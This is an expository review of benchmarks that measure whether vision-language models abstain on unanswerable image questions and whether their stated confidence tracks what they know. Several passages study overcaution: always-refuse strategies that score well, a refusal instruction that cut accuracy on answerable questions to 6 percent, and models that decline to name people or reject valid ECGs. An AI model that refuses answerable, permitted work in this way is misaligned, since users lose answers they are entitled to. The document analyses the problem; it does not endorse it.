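VizWiz, which Gurari and colleagues released in 2018, contains more than 30,000 questions that blind people asked about photographs they had taken. The images did not have to be degraded deliberately, because photographers who cannot see the screen sometimes blur the object or miss it altogether. Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023) object in *UNK-VQA* that many of the unanswerable questions have little to do with the picture, so a model can learn to spot the mismatch without looking closely.

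A year before VizWiz, Kafle and Kanan included a category of "absurd" questions in a collection called TDIUC. They listed objects missing from an image, then borrowed questions about those objects from other images, so a photograph of a kitchen might come with a question about the colour of a horse. The right response to all of the more than 300,000 absurd questions is to decline, so a model that always refuses gets full marks on them. Chandu and colleagues tested Qwen-VL-Chat, a model from 2023, on 5,000 of these questions, and it scored 95.1 percent accuracy. On 5,000 questions from UNK-VQA, which includes answerable ones, it scored 41.3 percent.

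In 2022, Whitehead and colleagues studied abstention as a way for a model to avoid its own errors. In selective visual question answering, a system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. In the earlier example of ten moth questions, a model gave five right answers with a confidence of 0.9 and five other answers, one of them right, with a confidence of 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 gives 50 percent coverage and no risk, while a threshold of 0.2 gives full coverage and 40 percent risk. Abstaining helps here whenever the answer would have been wrong, whether because the moth was blurred or because it was unfamiliar.

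UNK-VQA contains 10,000 questions that Guo and colleagues made by altering a popular collection of questions about everyday photographs. For some, they changed the text by replacing a noun with a related one ("bridge" became "tunnel") or negating the question. For others, they changed the image by substituting a similar one that lacked the key object, covering the object with a black mask, or pasting background over it. Many altered questions can still be answered, so at least three paid workers judged each one. Negated questions often have too many answers rather than none. For example, a question about what a man in a photograph is not holding has countless correct answers.

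The newest scores on this test come from *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, November 2026), though the model it tested, LLaVA-1.6 7B, dates from early 2024. Each question had four options, including "Unanswerable". The model got 37.5 percent of the answerable questions and 33.2 percent of the unanswerable ones right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing on either set. When it was instructed to refuse if the image was insufficient, its score rose to 93.8 percent on the unanswerable questions and fell to 6.1 percent on the answerable ones. The instruction also listed missing objects, incoherent questions and "knowledge not present in the image" as reasons to refuse. A model that followed it literally would refuse to say where a Pale Tussock moth lives even if it could answer correctly.

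### Erasing the spoon

CertainlyUncertain, by Chandu and colleagues, first appeared in July 2024 and contains 178,000 questions on about 96,000 images. It uses contrastive pairs, matching each unanswerable question with an answerable one, so a model that refuses every question gets only about half marks.

Nearly half of the pairs in the collection use the same question with two versions of an image. For example, one question asks what the spoon in a photograph is made of, and the answer is metal. To make the second version, a segmentation program finds and masks the spoon, and an inpainting model fills the hole with plausible background. The expected answer is then "I don't know". For each of the other pairs, GPT-4 read a detailed caption of a single image and wrote one question that the image answers and one that it does not. Chandu and colleagues illustrate their five categories with a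 photograph of an aeroplane.

| Category | Unanswerable question | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Extraneous | What type of runway did it take off from? | Not visible |
| Knowledge | Who is the pilot? | Needs outside data |
| Complexity | How many clouds are there? | Too hard to count |
| Temporal | Will it meet turbulence? | Lies in the future |
| Ambiguity | Which engine is working? | Many answers |

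The knowledge category expects every model to answer "I don't know" to questions that need specialised or up-to-date information, so it doesn't test uncertainty about world knowledge. A model that correctly placed the Pale Tussock in Europe and Asia could lose the mark. The pilot question avoids this problem because almost no model could know the answer, but it tests for missing evidence instead.

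The inpainting also fails fairly often. One of the researchers checked 6,000 of the test questions made this way and discarded about 1,200, in some cases because the object was still in the image. The same pipeline produced the training questions, so a similar share of those may be faulty.

In the 2024 tests, GPT-4V reached 71.7 percent accuracy on a sample of 100 questions per category. LLaVA-1.6-34B reached 66.6 percent and Qwen-VL-Chat 63.9 percent. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 47.5 percent, slightly less than it would have scored by refusing every question. Erased objects were the hardest of the three categories that Chandu and colleagues class as epistemic.

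### A metric that rewards boldness

Accuracy ignores how sure a model is, so Chandu and colleagues also introduced confidence-weighted accuracy. They ask the model whether its own answer is correct and take the probability of "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", as its confidence P. With a for the accuracy of the answer (1, 0.5 or 0), the score is

a × P if the answer earns any credit, and −P if it earns none.

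A right answer at 0.9 confidence scores 0.9, a wrong one at 0.9 scores −0.9, and a wrong one at 0.1 scores −0.1. The score penalises confident errors, as intended, but it is not a proper scoring rule. If a model has probability p of being right and reports confidence c, its expected score is pc − (1 − p)c = c(2p − 1), which is highest at c = 1 whenever p is above one half. A model that is right 60 percent of the time scores 0.12 on average if it reports 0.6 and 0.20 if it reports 1. Training on this score as a reward, which the paper suggests as a possibility, would push confidence to the extremes.

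A large gap between accuracy and confidence-weighted score does not necessarily mean that a model is poorly calibrated, although the researchers interpret it that way. Qwen-VL-Chat had 63.9 percent accuracy and a confidence-weighted score of 13.5, but a perfectly calibrated model that reported 0.64 confidence on every answer would score only about 18. Qwen-VL-Chat's expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.79 on the unanswerable questions is better evidence of miscalibration.

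### What fine-tuning on the pairs changed

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning Qwen-VL-Chat on CertainlyUncertain raised its accuracy on the held-out questions from 63.9 to 78.6 percent and lowered its ECE on the unanswerable ones from 0.79 to 0.31. Fine-tuning it on LLaVA's general instruction data gave an accuracy of 62.6 percent, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. Having the model refuse to answer when its confidence fell below a threshold gave 66.9 percent. Preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two answers, gave 69.3 percent and barely changed the ECE.

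Some of the improvement carried over to other tests. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 60.7 percent on UNK-VQA, but only from 66.9 to 68.4 percent on VizWiz, which uses naturally poor photographs.

When Chandu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on the new questions in place of its usual instruction data, its score on ordinary visual questions dropped from 76.9 to 50.0. When they trained it on both sets, the score was 77.4.

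As with the probe for degraded pictures, the model could be detecting the editing rather than the missing spoon, since only the unanswerable picture in each pair is inpainted. Chandu and colleagues also erased random, irrelevant objects from the answerable pictures, and report that performance hardly changed. The gain on UNK-VQA also suggests that the model isn't just detecting inpainting, because that dataset's pictures are edited with black masks and pasted patches instead. Neither result rules out that signs of retouching helped somewhat.

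### When none of the options fits

Multiple-choice questions can be made unanswerable in another way. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces MM-UPD, a collection of three sets made from an existing benchmark, with 2,095 questions in all. An original item might, for example, show a Pale Tussock and ask which insect it is.

- In the absent-answer set (820 questions), "Pale Tussock" disappears from the options and the other insects stay.
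- In the incompatible-answers set (919 questions), the options come from some other question and might be four colours.
- In the incompatible-question set (356 questions), the picture comes from elsewhere. The paper's own example is an exam question about where an artefact was unearthed, printed beside a picture of Pikachu.

The main metric is dual accuracy, which credits a model only if it answers the original question correctly and declines to answer the broken version. A model that always refuses or never refuses therefore scores zero. To get credit, a model must also succeed each time the researchers repeat the question with the options reordered.

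The table gives dual accuracy from the paper's first version (March 2024), in percent. "Extra option" means the list included "None of the above" or, for unrelated images, a statement that the image and question were irrelevant. "Instruction" means the prompt included an instruction to choose such a reply if nothing fitted.

| Model and prompt | Absent answer | Incompatible answers | Incompatible question |
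|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, no hint | 49.0 | 61.2 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4V, instruction | 56.1 | 60.7 | 57.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, no hint | 53.2 | 56.7 | 53.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, extra option | 29.9 | 22.6 | 50.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, instruction | 55.2 | 61.9 | 72.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, no hint | 0.6 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, extra option | 38.8 | 46.1 | 39.3 |

Adding an extra answer option raised LLaVA-1.5's score from almost zero to about 40 percent but lowered LLaVA-NeXT-34B's by more than 20 points on two of the sets. Miyai and colleagues suspect that "None of the above" was rarely the correct answer in LLaVA-NeXT's training data. If so, the score partly reflects how familiar a model is with the answer format.

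They also fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-34B on ordinary questions plus one type of broken question, then tested it on all three types. After training on questions with incompatible answers, the model declined 96.1 percent of that type, but only 46.7 percent of questions with an absent answer and 32.0 percent of those with an unrelated image. After training on unrelated images, it declined 95.8 percent of that type and 55.8 percent of questions with an absent answer. If abstention were a single skill, training on one type should have helped more with the others.

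Hasanov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by altering the internal activity of LLaVA-1.6 7B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They strengthened the features that accompany abstaining and weakened those that accompany answering. Dual accuracy rose by four to eight points on each set. On unrelated images it reached 57.6 percent, higher than with any simpler method they tried. On absent answers it reached 30.2 percent, below the 41.3 percent achieved by refusing whenever the output probabilities were low.

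Multiple-choice questions that leave out the correct answer are an odd test of uncertainty, because a model may see a moth perfectly and know its name. Miyai and colleagues even give credit for naming the missing option. With these questions, they measure whether a model will reject the options it is given.

### Exam figures and documents with the evidence damaged

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, April 2026) applied these ideas to harder material. Its benchmark, MM-AQA, has 2,079 questions, 942 of them unanswerable. The questions draw on university-level science exams with figures (553) and long documents such as financial reports (1,526).

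The test items were altered using a set of 22 transformations. For exam questions, the choice of transformation depended on how much the question relies on its image. If the figure was essential, it was damaged, and if it was decorative, the text was rewritten. Document questions were altered to vary whether the evidence is sufficient, by hiding pages, corrupting numbers, adding contradictions or moving the question outside the period the document covers. In one item, the task is to identify a numbered structure in a cross-section of the left leg, with twenty black rectangles placed over the figure. In another, the year in a question about Netflix's operating leases was changed from 2015 to 2031.

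The tests measure accuracy on answerable questions and the share of unanswerable ones on which the model abstains. The ordinary prompt did not mention abstaining. A stern prompt warned that the user would face prison and a fine for any mistake, and told the model to reply "I Don't Know" if unsure. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions.

| Model | Exams, ordinary | Exams, stern | Documents, ordinary | Documents, stern |
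|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 41.7% | 17.0% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 37.2% | 2.0% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | 4.0% | 18.2% | 3.6% | 37.9% |

The jump reflects more than a general increase in refusals. Judging by the published rates, Sonnet 4.5 declined only about 5 percent of the answerable exam questions under the stern prompt, and its accuracy on them fell only from 60.7 to 59.7 percent. GPT-5's accuracy fell more, from 68.3 to 61.8 percent. Madhusudhan and colleagues infer that the models have some signal that the evidence is insufficient but do not act on it by default.

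The quality control supports this. Two VLMs from the same families as the tested ones judged every altered question. Questions that both called unanswerable were included, and a person decided when they disagreed. So models much like GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 had recognised many of these questions as unanswerable when asked directly. The near-zero abstention rates under the ordinary prompt show how rarely the models abstain without being asked to, which matters to users, but they are a poor measure of how well the models can detect unanswerable questions.

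Adding a second model call to check each answer raised abstention further. With Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the system declined up to 95.2 percent of the unanswerable document questions, but its accuracy on answerable ones was 46.2 percent. No arrangement exceeded 65 percent on both measures. The paper also estimates that a human expert would do far better. This estimate was extrapolated from other benchmarks, without testing any experts, and assumes that an expert would decline 98.5 percent of the unanswerable questions.

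GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger models, so these scores should not be taken as estimates of how systems perform in late 2026.

### Absent evidence and contradictory evidence

Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain when evidence is absent but try to reconcile evidence that is degraded or contradictory. Their breakdown by type of damage covers only Sonnet 4.5, run with the stern prompt and step-by-step reasoning.

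| Source | Damage | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Exams | Question rewritten to ask for something unavailable | 78.5% |
| Exams | Question given several defensible answers or a contradictory premise | 45.8% |
| Exams | Figure blurred, darkened or barred | 43.3% |
| Exams | Figure heavily masked or cropped | 26.2% |
| Documents | Evidence hidden, masked or blurred | 86.4% |
| Documents | Numbers erased or altered, columns merged | 71.4% |
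| Documents | Question or table changed to make the inference impossible | 64.8% |
| Documents | Contradictory note added | 37.6% |

The document results fit the conclusion well, but the exam results don't, because masked and cropped figures produced the least abstention of all, even though they most plainly lack the evidence. Blur is also hard to classify. The benchmark counts a blurred document figure as removed evidence but a blurred exam figure as occlusion. In a separate run with a confidence threshold, Sonnet 4.5 declined 96.4 percent of the blurred document figures and fewer than half of the occlusion cases.

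The paper's explanation is that abstention depends on how obvious it is from the input that something is wrong. A hidden page leaves an obvious gap, but a masked circuit diagram still has visible fragments and comes with a coherent question, so the model tries to answer from the fragments. This explanation accounts for more of the table than the contrast between absent and degraded evidence. However, it is partly a description after the fact, and some of the groups are small, with 48 questions in one and 54 in another.

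The items with contradictory notes can also penalise a reasonable answer. One item asks for the colour of a layer in a diagram, then adds a note that a later revision of the document shades it grey. The diagram is intact and shows another colour. Only abstention counts as correct, but a careful person might well give the colour shown in this figure, whatever the later revision did. The model answered in 62.4 percent of cases, and some of those answers may be of this kind.

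### Questions that give themselves away

A model can recognise some unanswerable questions without looking at the picture. The last column of this table is based on how the researchers built the items. Testing it would require a separate experiment with the images removed.

| Item | What it mainly measures | Can the text alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred or darkened figure | Perceptual uncertainty | No |
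| Masked region, hidden page | Missing evidence | No |
| Pilot's name, future turbulence | Missing evidence | Usually |
| Erased spoon, absurd question, unrelated image | False premise | No |
| Correct option removed | False premise about the options | Rarely |
| Options from another question | False premise about the options | Yes |
| Several defensible answers | Ambiguity | Often |
| Contradictory note | Conflict between sources | Partly |

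The question about the erased spoon belongs with the false-premise questions because it presupposes a spoon that is no longer in the image. "There is no spoon in this picture" would be a better reply than "I don't know". The runway question is different because the plane must have taken off from somewhere, but the photograph doesn't show where.

Guo and colleagues used a language model to discard rewritten questions that had become much less natural, because odd wording alone might reveal the change. Miyai and colleagues removed 13 percent of their original questions because they could be answered from the text alone. A model can still solve the incompatible-answers set without the image, since four colours can't be the answer to "How many people are there?" The caption-based questions in CertainlyUncertain have the same weakness. Both questions in a pair share the same image, so a model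 could learn to answer "I don't know" to questions about the future without using its image encoder.

In MM-AQA, the exam questions that models most often detect as unanswerable are also the ones that depend least on the image. The researchers rewrote the text of a question only where the figure was decorative or gave partial help. One original question asks how fast the foot of a sliding 25-foot ladder moves, which a student can work out without a drawing. Declining 78.5 percent of the rewritten questions is therefore mostly evidence of careful reading of the text.

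### Why one abstention score is not enough

If these items are combined into a single score, the result depends on the mixture. Sonnet 4.5's rates were 78.5 percent on rewritten exam questions and 26.2 percent on masked figures. The same model would score 68 percent on a test with four rewritten questions for every masked figure, and 37 percent with the reverse mixture. A developer could raise the score considerably by improving how the model handles badly worded questions, without helping a blind user with a half-covered label.

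Separate scores for each type of image damage, with matched answerable examples for each, would avoid most of these problems. The tests would still not isolate gaps in world knowledge. Unlike an insufficient photograph, which can be unanswerable for everyone, a gap in knowledge is specific to a model, so testing for one requires first finding out what that model knows.

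## Tests of whether models know the limits of their factual knowledge

Researchers test whether a model knows the limits of its knowledge by asking it ordinary questions with known answers and checking whether its confidence is lower when its answers are wrong. Ding, Ni and Bi (2025) tested three small open models this way in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*: Qwen2.5-VL 7B, DeepSeek-VL2 16B and LLaVA-1.5 7B.

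The sample included 500 to 550 questions from each of three collections. Visual7W mainly tests whether a model understands what is in the picture, and MMMU Pro requires both exam knowledge and the ability to read difficult figures. Dyn-VQA comes closest to the case where the image is clear but the model lacks a fact it needs. In one example, the model is given a picture of Mars and has to say how many humans have landed on the planet shown.

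### Token probability, agreement and stated confidence

The first signal comes from the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens of its own answer. Ding and colleagues summarise them as perplexity, which for n tokens is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

An answer counts as confident if its perplexity falls below a threshold. Suppose a model gives the range of the Pale Tussock in three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.36, so the perplexity is 0.36^(-1/3), or about 1.41. If every token had a probability of 1, the perplexity would be 1. Perplexity also rises with uncertainty about wording, so a model that splits its probability between "Eurasia" and "Europe and Asia" is rated less confident even though both phrases describe the same range.

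Measuring agreement between sampled answers avoids that problem. The model answers once by always choosing the most likely token, then ten more times with some randomness. A small language model checks how many of the ten mean the same as the first answer, and the method then compares the share that match with a threshold. This takes eleven answers per question instead of one.

For stated confidence, the researchers simply ask the model whether it is certain, either together with the answer or in a second question afterwards.

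Each signal is classified as "sure" or "unsure". The table shows the main measure, alignment, which is the percentage of questions on which the model was either sure and right or unsure and wrong.

| Model and questions | Token probability | Agreement | Stated with the answer | Stated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, Dyn-VQA | 79 | 54 | 76 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, Visual7W | 60 | 57 | 58 | 55 |
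| Qwen2.5-VL, MMMU Pro | 61 | 53 | 49 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-VL2, Dyn-VQA | 79 | 80 | 65 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-VL2, Visual7W | 63 | 65 | 28 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-VL2, MMMU Pro | 53 | 60 | 27 | 42 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Dyn-VQA | 85 | 90 | 53 | 25 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Visual7W | 71 | 71 | 41 | 42 |
| LLaVA-1.5, MMMU Pro | 68 | 67 | 25 | 33 |

Averaged over the nine rows, token probability scores 69 percent and agreement scores 66 percent. Stated confidence scores 47 percent when the model gives it with the answer and 39 percent when the model gives it afterwards, and its errors are mostly overconfident. When asked afterwards about its Dyn-VQA answers, Qwen2.5-VL expressed confidence in a wrong answer on 67 percent of the questions and doubt about a right one on 0.2 percent. Ding and colleagues suspect that the model treats the answer it has just written as evidence that it can answer.

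Part of the gap comes from the method. The researchers used held-out questions to set the thresholds for token probability and agreement, but a stated yes or no has no threshold to adjust. When they asked for a probability after the answer and fitted a threshold to that, the average for confidence stated afterwards rose from 39 to 62 percent, much closer to the averages for the other two signals.

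Agreement between samples worked least well with Qwen2.5-VL, which tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Rewording the question between samples raised alignment on Dyn-VQA from 54 to 80 percent. Agreement measures only how stable an answer is, so a model that has learned the wrong geographic range for the Pale Tussock moth may still give the same answer every time.

### The score for always being unsure

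Most answers to Dyn-VQA were wrong, with accuracy of about 18 percent for Qwen2.5-VL, 15 percent for DeepSeek-VL2 and 9 percent for LLaVA. Marking every answer as unsure would therefore give these models alignments of about 82, 85 and 91 percent, higher than any Dyn-VQA score in the table for the same model. In one test, LLaVA took back all its answers when told "I don't think your answer is right", and its alignment was 90 percent.

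Qwen2.5-VL was right more often on the other two collections, so treating every answer as wrong would be correct only 56 percent of the time on Visual7W and 54 percent on MMMU Pro. Using token probability to judge the answers is about 4 and 6 points more accurate, which is weak evidence that the model's confidence reflects its knowledge.

### The same questions without the picture

Dyn-VQA also has a text version of each question, which names the pictured subject, such as Mars, instead of showing it. Ding and colleagues gave this version to the language model underlying each VLM, or a close relative of it. Each model stated its confidence along with its answer. In all three cases, the VLM was less accurate than the language model, but its confidence matched the correctness of its answers more often. Ding and colleagues conclude that the VLMs are better at judging their own limits, perhaps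 because they detect the difficulty of combining an image with text.

A stricter test is whether a model was right more often on the answers it was sure of than on the ones it doubted. The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, show this comparison. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Input | Accuracy | Unsure | Alignment | Right when sure | Right when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
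| Qwen2.5-VL | Picture | 18 | 78 | 76 | 38 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 | Text | 28 | 79 | 73 | 53 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | Picture | 15 | 79 | 65 | 2 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | Text | 22 | 16 | 34 | 24 | 15 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Picture | 9 | 49 | 53 | 13 | 4 |
| Vicuna-1.5 | Text | 14 | 1 | 15 | 14 | Too few |

The picture hardly changed how often Qwen expressed doubt. Its alignment rose because more of the answers it expressed doubt about were wrong, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than in text. DeepSeek-VL2 expressed doubt about far more answers than the text model did, which nearly doubled its alignment, but its few confident answers were almost all wrong. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-VL2 itself the text questions, about 30 percent of its confident answers were right. LLaVA is the only one of the three models whose match between doubt and error plausibly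 improved with the picture, but the text model expressed doubt too rarely for a fair comparison.

So a picture can make a model more hesitant without making it better at identifying which facts it lacks. In these figures, every wrong answer counts as a gap in knowledge, even when the model misread the picture.

### Permission to answer "unknown"

Ding and colleagues warned the models that they would be punished for being certain and wrong. The warning cut the text-only Qwen2.5's confident errors from 10 to 2 percent of questions, but raised those of Qwen2.5-VL from 14 to 21 percent. It reduced overconfidence in the 72-billion-parameter version, so the smaller model may just be worse at following instructions.

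Simply inviting models to abstain works better on some images. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, asked six VLMs to sort 3,000 photographs into ten everyday categories, such as cat, ship and truck, and to answer "unknown" for anything else. Of these photographs, 1,200 belonged to none of the categories. A journal version appeared the following year as *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*.

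A second test used electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The models had to label 1,000 real ECGs as normal or abnormal and reject 500 drawings of random lines. The last column was calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Photographs outside the categories rejected | Random lines rejected | Real ECGs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 72% | 31% | 7% |
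| Qwen 2 7B | 76% | 99% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 78% | 100% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97% | 97% | 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 99% | 100% | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 100% | 89% |

Every model wrongly rejected less than 3 percent of the photographs that fit a category. The older models' results depended on the wording of the prompt. When Qwen 2 had to give only a label, it rejected 22 percent of the photographs that fit no category, but it rejected 92 percent when it described each picture first. The difference was negligible for GPT-4o-mini.

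The researchers also corrupted 1,000 everyday photographs with noise, blur and other damage. Accuracy fell as the damage increased. When the researchers told the models to answer "unknown" if an image was too ambiguous, the models rejected more of the worst images, and their accuracy on the rest was nearly perfect in several settings. The instruction made the models more reliable but did not help them recognise more of the pictures, which is the trade-off between coverage and risk known from selective question answering.

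Wang and Nalisnick asked vision-language models to classify 5,000 images from Galaxy Zoo 2, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies by shape. The models could choose one of four shapes or answer "unknown". Wang and Nalisnick measured each image's ambiguity by how much the volunteers disagreed about it. Accuracy fell as disagreement rose, and allowing the models to answer "unknown" improved it only marginally.

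### Measuring doubt by the variety of captions

A rejection is a yes-or-no signal, so the researchers also wanted a score for how uncertain an image made a model. They had the model write 20 captions for the same image with some randomness, and turned each caption into a vector e, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Caption diversity is

D = 1 − average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of captions,

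where the cosine is near 1 for captions that mean nearly the same. Twenty captions make 190 pairs. If a blurred moth becomes "a leaf", "a moth" and "a piece of bark", the cosines are low and D is high.

Captions became more varied as the photographs became more corrupted, and they varied more for images that a model rejected than for those it classified. On the galaxies, neither caption diversity nor the models' confidence, measured by sampling several answers, changed with how much the volunteers disagreed. A user could therefore find out without labelled data that a model's abstentions are unreliable for some type of image, but would need a set of images already known to vary in ambiguity.

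### Does noticing doubt take knowledge of the subject?

Wang and Nalisnick attribute the galaxy result to a lack of expertise. This makes sense for borderline cases, because a viewer has to know what faint spiral arms look like to notice that it is unclear whether a galaxy has them. Similarly, someone who has never heard of the Pale Tussock's close relatives has no reason to hesitate over the name.

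However, the experiment doesn't isolate expertise, because the two tests differed in more than their subject. Damage to a photograph is visible whatever the subject, while the galaxies were themselves ambiguous. The galaxy prompt also began by telling the model that it was an expert astronomer, which may have discouraged it from abstaining. The prompt for everyday photographs assigned no such role. Some of the models' "errors" may also be defensible, because the volunteers' most common answer was treated as correct even when fewer than half of them agreed on it.

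GPT-4o-mini rejected 89 percent of the real ECG traces, which Wang and Nalisnick treat as excessive. But the prompt told models to answer "unknown" if a signal did not look like an ECG or if they could not classify it. Rejection is therefore the right response for a model that cannot read ECGs, and counts as false abstention only if the model could have classified the trace. The published scores don't show whether models correctly labelled the traces they accepted, so Qwen 2 7B, which has the best score on this test, may have been guessing between normal and abnormal.

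A model may thus need little expertise to recognise that it can't do a type of task at all, but much more to recognise which cases are close. The galaxy results fit this explanation, but a proper test would be to train a model on galaxies and check whether it begins to reject galaxies more often when the volunteers disagree about them. Blurring some of the galaxy images would show whether the original models can at least reject obviously bad images.

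### Scoring the name and the fact separately

Fact-seeking benchmarks ask short questions with a single correct answer, and several recent ones try to separate recognition from knowledge of the fact. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualSimpleQA*, wrote 500 questions in two forms, much like the comparison in the attribution tree. One shows two chairs and asks in which city their art style originated, and its text version supplies the word "Rococo". Accuracy on the text version measures knowledge, and the relative drop with the picture measures recognition:

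relative degradation = (text accuracy − picture accuracy) / text accuracy.

GPT-4o scored 77.6 percent with text and 67.6 percent with pictures, a relative drop of 12.9 percent. The relative drop was 20.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 42.6 percent for LLaVA-OneVision 7B.

*SimpleVQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of its 2,025 questions with a simpler "atomic" question. For example, the full question might ask when the person in the picture was born, and the atomic one who the person is. On 569 difficult questions, GPT-4o correctly answered 56.2 percent of the full questions and 56.9 percent of the atomic ones. Giving it the atomic answer raised its accuracy on the full questions only to 61.7 percent. InternVL2.5-78B gained the most, rising from 55.4 to 70.0 percent. For these models and questions, not knowing the fact was a bigger obstacle than not recognizing the subject.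 Min and colleagues (2026), by contrast, found that naming the entity fixed most misrecognitions.

*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the second step and asks only for names, in 3,500 questions about subjects such as species, buildings and products. A model and a human annotator checked that each picture was clear enough to identify its subject, so a tested model's failures should mostly reflect names it has not learned. The subjects that models missed tended to have names that are rare in a large image-caption vocabulary, which supports this interpretation.

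The table combines the WorldVQA results from February 2026 with SimpleVQA scores from *Kimi-K2.5*, the model card that Moonshot AI published in early 2026.

| Model | WorldVQA, correct | WorldVQA, not attempted | SimpleVQA, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4% | 0.6% | 69.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% | 2.1% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8% | 3.4% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% | 5.4% | 55.8% |

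The best score on SimpleVQA was 52.8 percent in early 2025 and has risen quickly since. WorldVQA is harder, partly because its makers dropped every question that five leading models all got right. Small models remain far behind on WorldVQA. In November 2026, Min and colleagues measured a score of 20.5 percent for Qwen3.5 9B.

*Beyond Entity Recognition* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 30,000 questions, including 10,000 about visual facts, such as what a person wore at a particular event. Supplying the entity's name improved accuracy on these 10,000 by about 1 percent, compared with about 39 percent on questions that depend on identifying something in the picture. Similarly, a model might recognise a Pale Tussock moth and describe its range but be unable to say what its caterpillar looks like. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 57.1 percent of all the questions without outside help, and GPT-5.4 answered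 37.5 percent.

### How the benchmarks treat abstention

Ma and colleagues report only accuracy, so a refusal counts the same as an error, which makes GPT-5.4's score hard to interpret. It nearly equals Gemini 3.1 Pro on the visual facts (56.6 against 57.0 percent) but scores far lower on questions that require identifying someone or something in the picture and then recalling a fact (23.8 against 60.2 percent). Some of those pictures come from a celebrity collection, and GPT-5.4 may have refused to name people it recognised. Zhou, Shao and colleagues excluded questions about people from their overall scores because several commercial models refused so many of them on privacy grounds.

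VisualSimpleQA, SimpleVQA and WorldVQA do count refusals separately. All three also report accuracy on attempted questions alone, which a model could push up by answering only the easiest few. SimpleVQA and WorldVQA therefore add an F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly, C, with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If A is the share attempted, the formula simplifies to

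F = 2C / (1 + A).

A model that answers every question and gets 40 percent right has an F-score of 0.40. If it declined half of the questions it would have got wrong, A, the share of questions attempted, would fall to 0.7 and F would rise to 0.47. The F-score therefore gives some credit for abstaining, but a guess still raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. For Gemini 3 Pro, which has an F-score of 47.5 percent, that threshold is about 24 percent.

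In the WorldVQA results, GPT-5.1 declined to answer most often, on 16.3 percent of questions. It was right on 29.3 percent of the questions it attempted, which hardly fits Zhou, Shao and colleagues' description of it as answering only when certain. GPT-5.2 was equally accurate on the questions it attempted but declined only 5.4 percent. When asked to state their confidence as a percentage, the models were severely overconfident. The lowest expected calibration error was 37.9 percent, for Kimi K2.5, and Gemini 3 Pro stated at least 95 percent confidence on more than 85 percent of the questions.

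The grading rules can also penalize an honest partial answer. WorldVQA counts "dog" as incorrect for a picture of a Bichon Frise, and it counts a wrong name as incorrect even if the model adds "I'm not sure". A reply such as "a moth, but I can't tell which" could count as incorrect because it is too general, or as not attempted because the model admits it doesn't know.

None of these benchmarks records whether a model was unsure of the subject's identity or of the fact asked about. They give the same label to every refusal, though a model may refuse because it could not make out the picture, did not recognise the subject, lacked the fact or was unwilling to identify a person. The totals in VisualSimpleQA suggest that the difference matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 7.6 percent of the text questions and 12.6 percent of the picture questions, as one would expect if some of its doubt was about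 recognition. Llama 3.2 11B refused less often with pictures than with text, 13.8 percent compared with 26.0 percent, while its wrong answers rose from 24.0 percent with text to 45.4 percent with pictures.

Wang and colleagues report only the total refusals for each version of the question. Comparing the responses within each pair would help separate uncertainty about the picture from missing knowledge, without any new data. If a model refuses the question about the chairs but answers when given the word "Rococo", it was probably uncertain about the picture. If it refuses both versions, it probably lacks the fact, although it may also have failed to recognise the style.

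## Tests of whether the answer depends on the image

Visual grounding is the degree to which a model's output depends on the image rather than on the text or prior expectations. When a model describes a photograph of a moth with "I see grey bands on the wings", it is reporting on the photograph only if the photograph led it to write those words. It might have written the same sentence because many moths have grey bands. If the photograph did not affect the output, neither the confidence nor the doubt the model expresses about the species is evidence of what it saw.

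### Removing, blanking or altering the picture

To test for grounding, researchers keep the question the same, change the image and compare the answers.

The simplest test is to send the question with no image. The model should point out that nothing is attached. If it describes a moth anyway, the description must come from the question and what the model learned in training.

A blank image is a slightly different test from a missing one, because the model still receives a picture and the encoder still produces visual tokens. Vo and colleagues used a white canvas to find questions that models could answer by guessing. The right reply to a blank image is "this picture is blank", and a model that has learned to notice a missing attachment may not give it.

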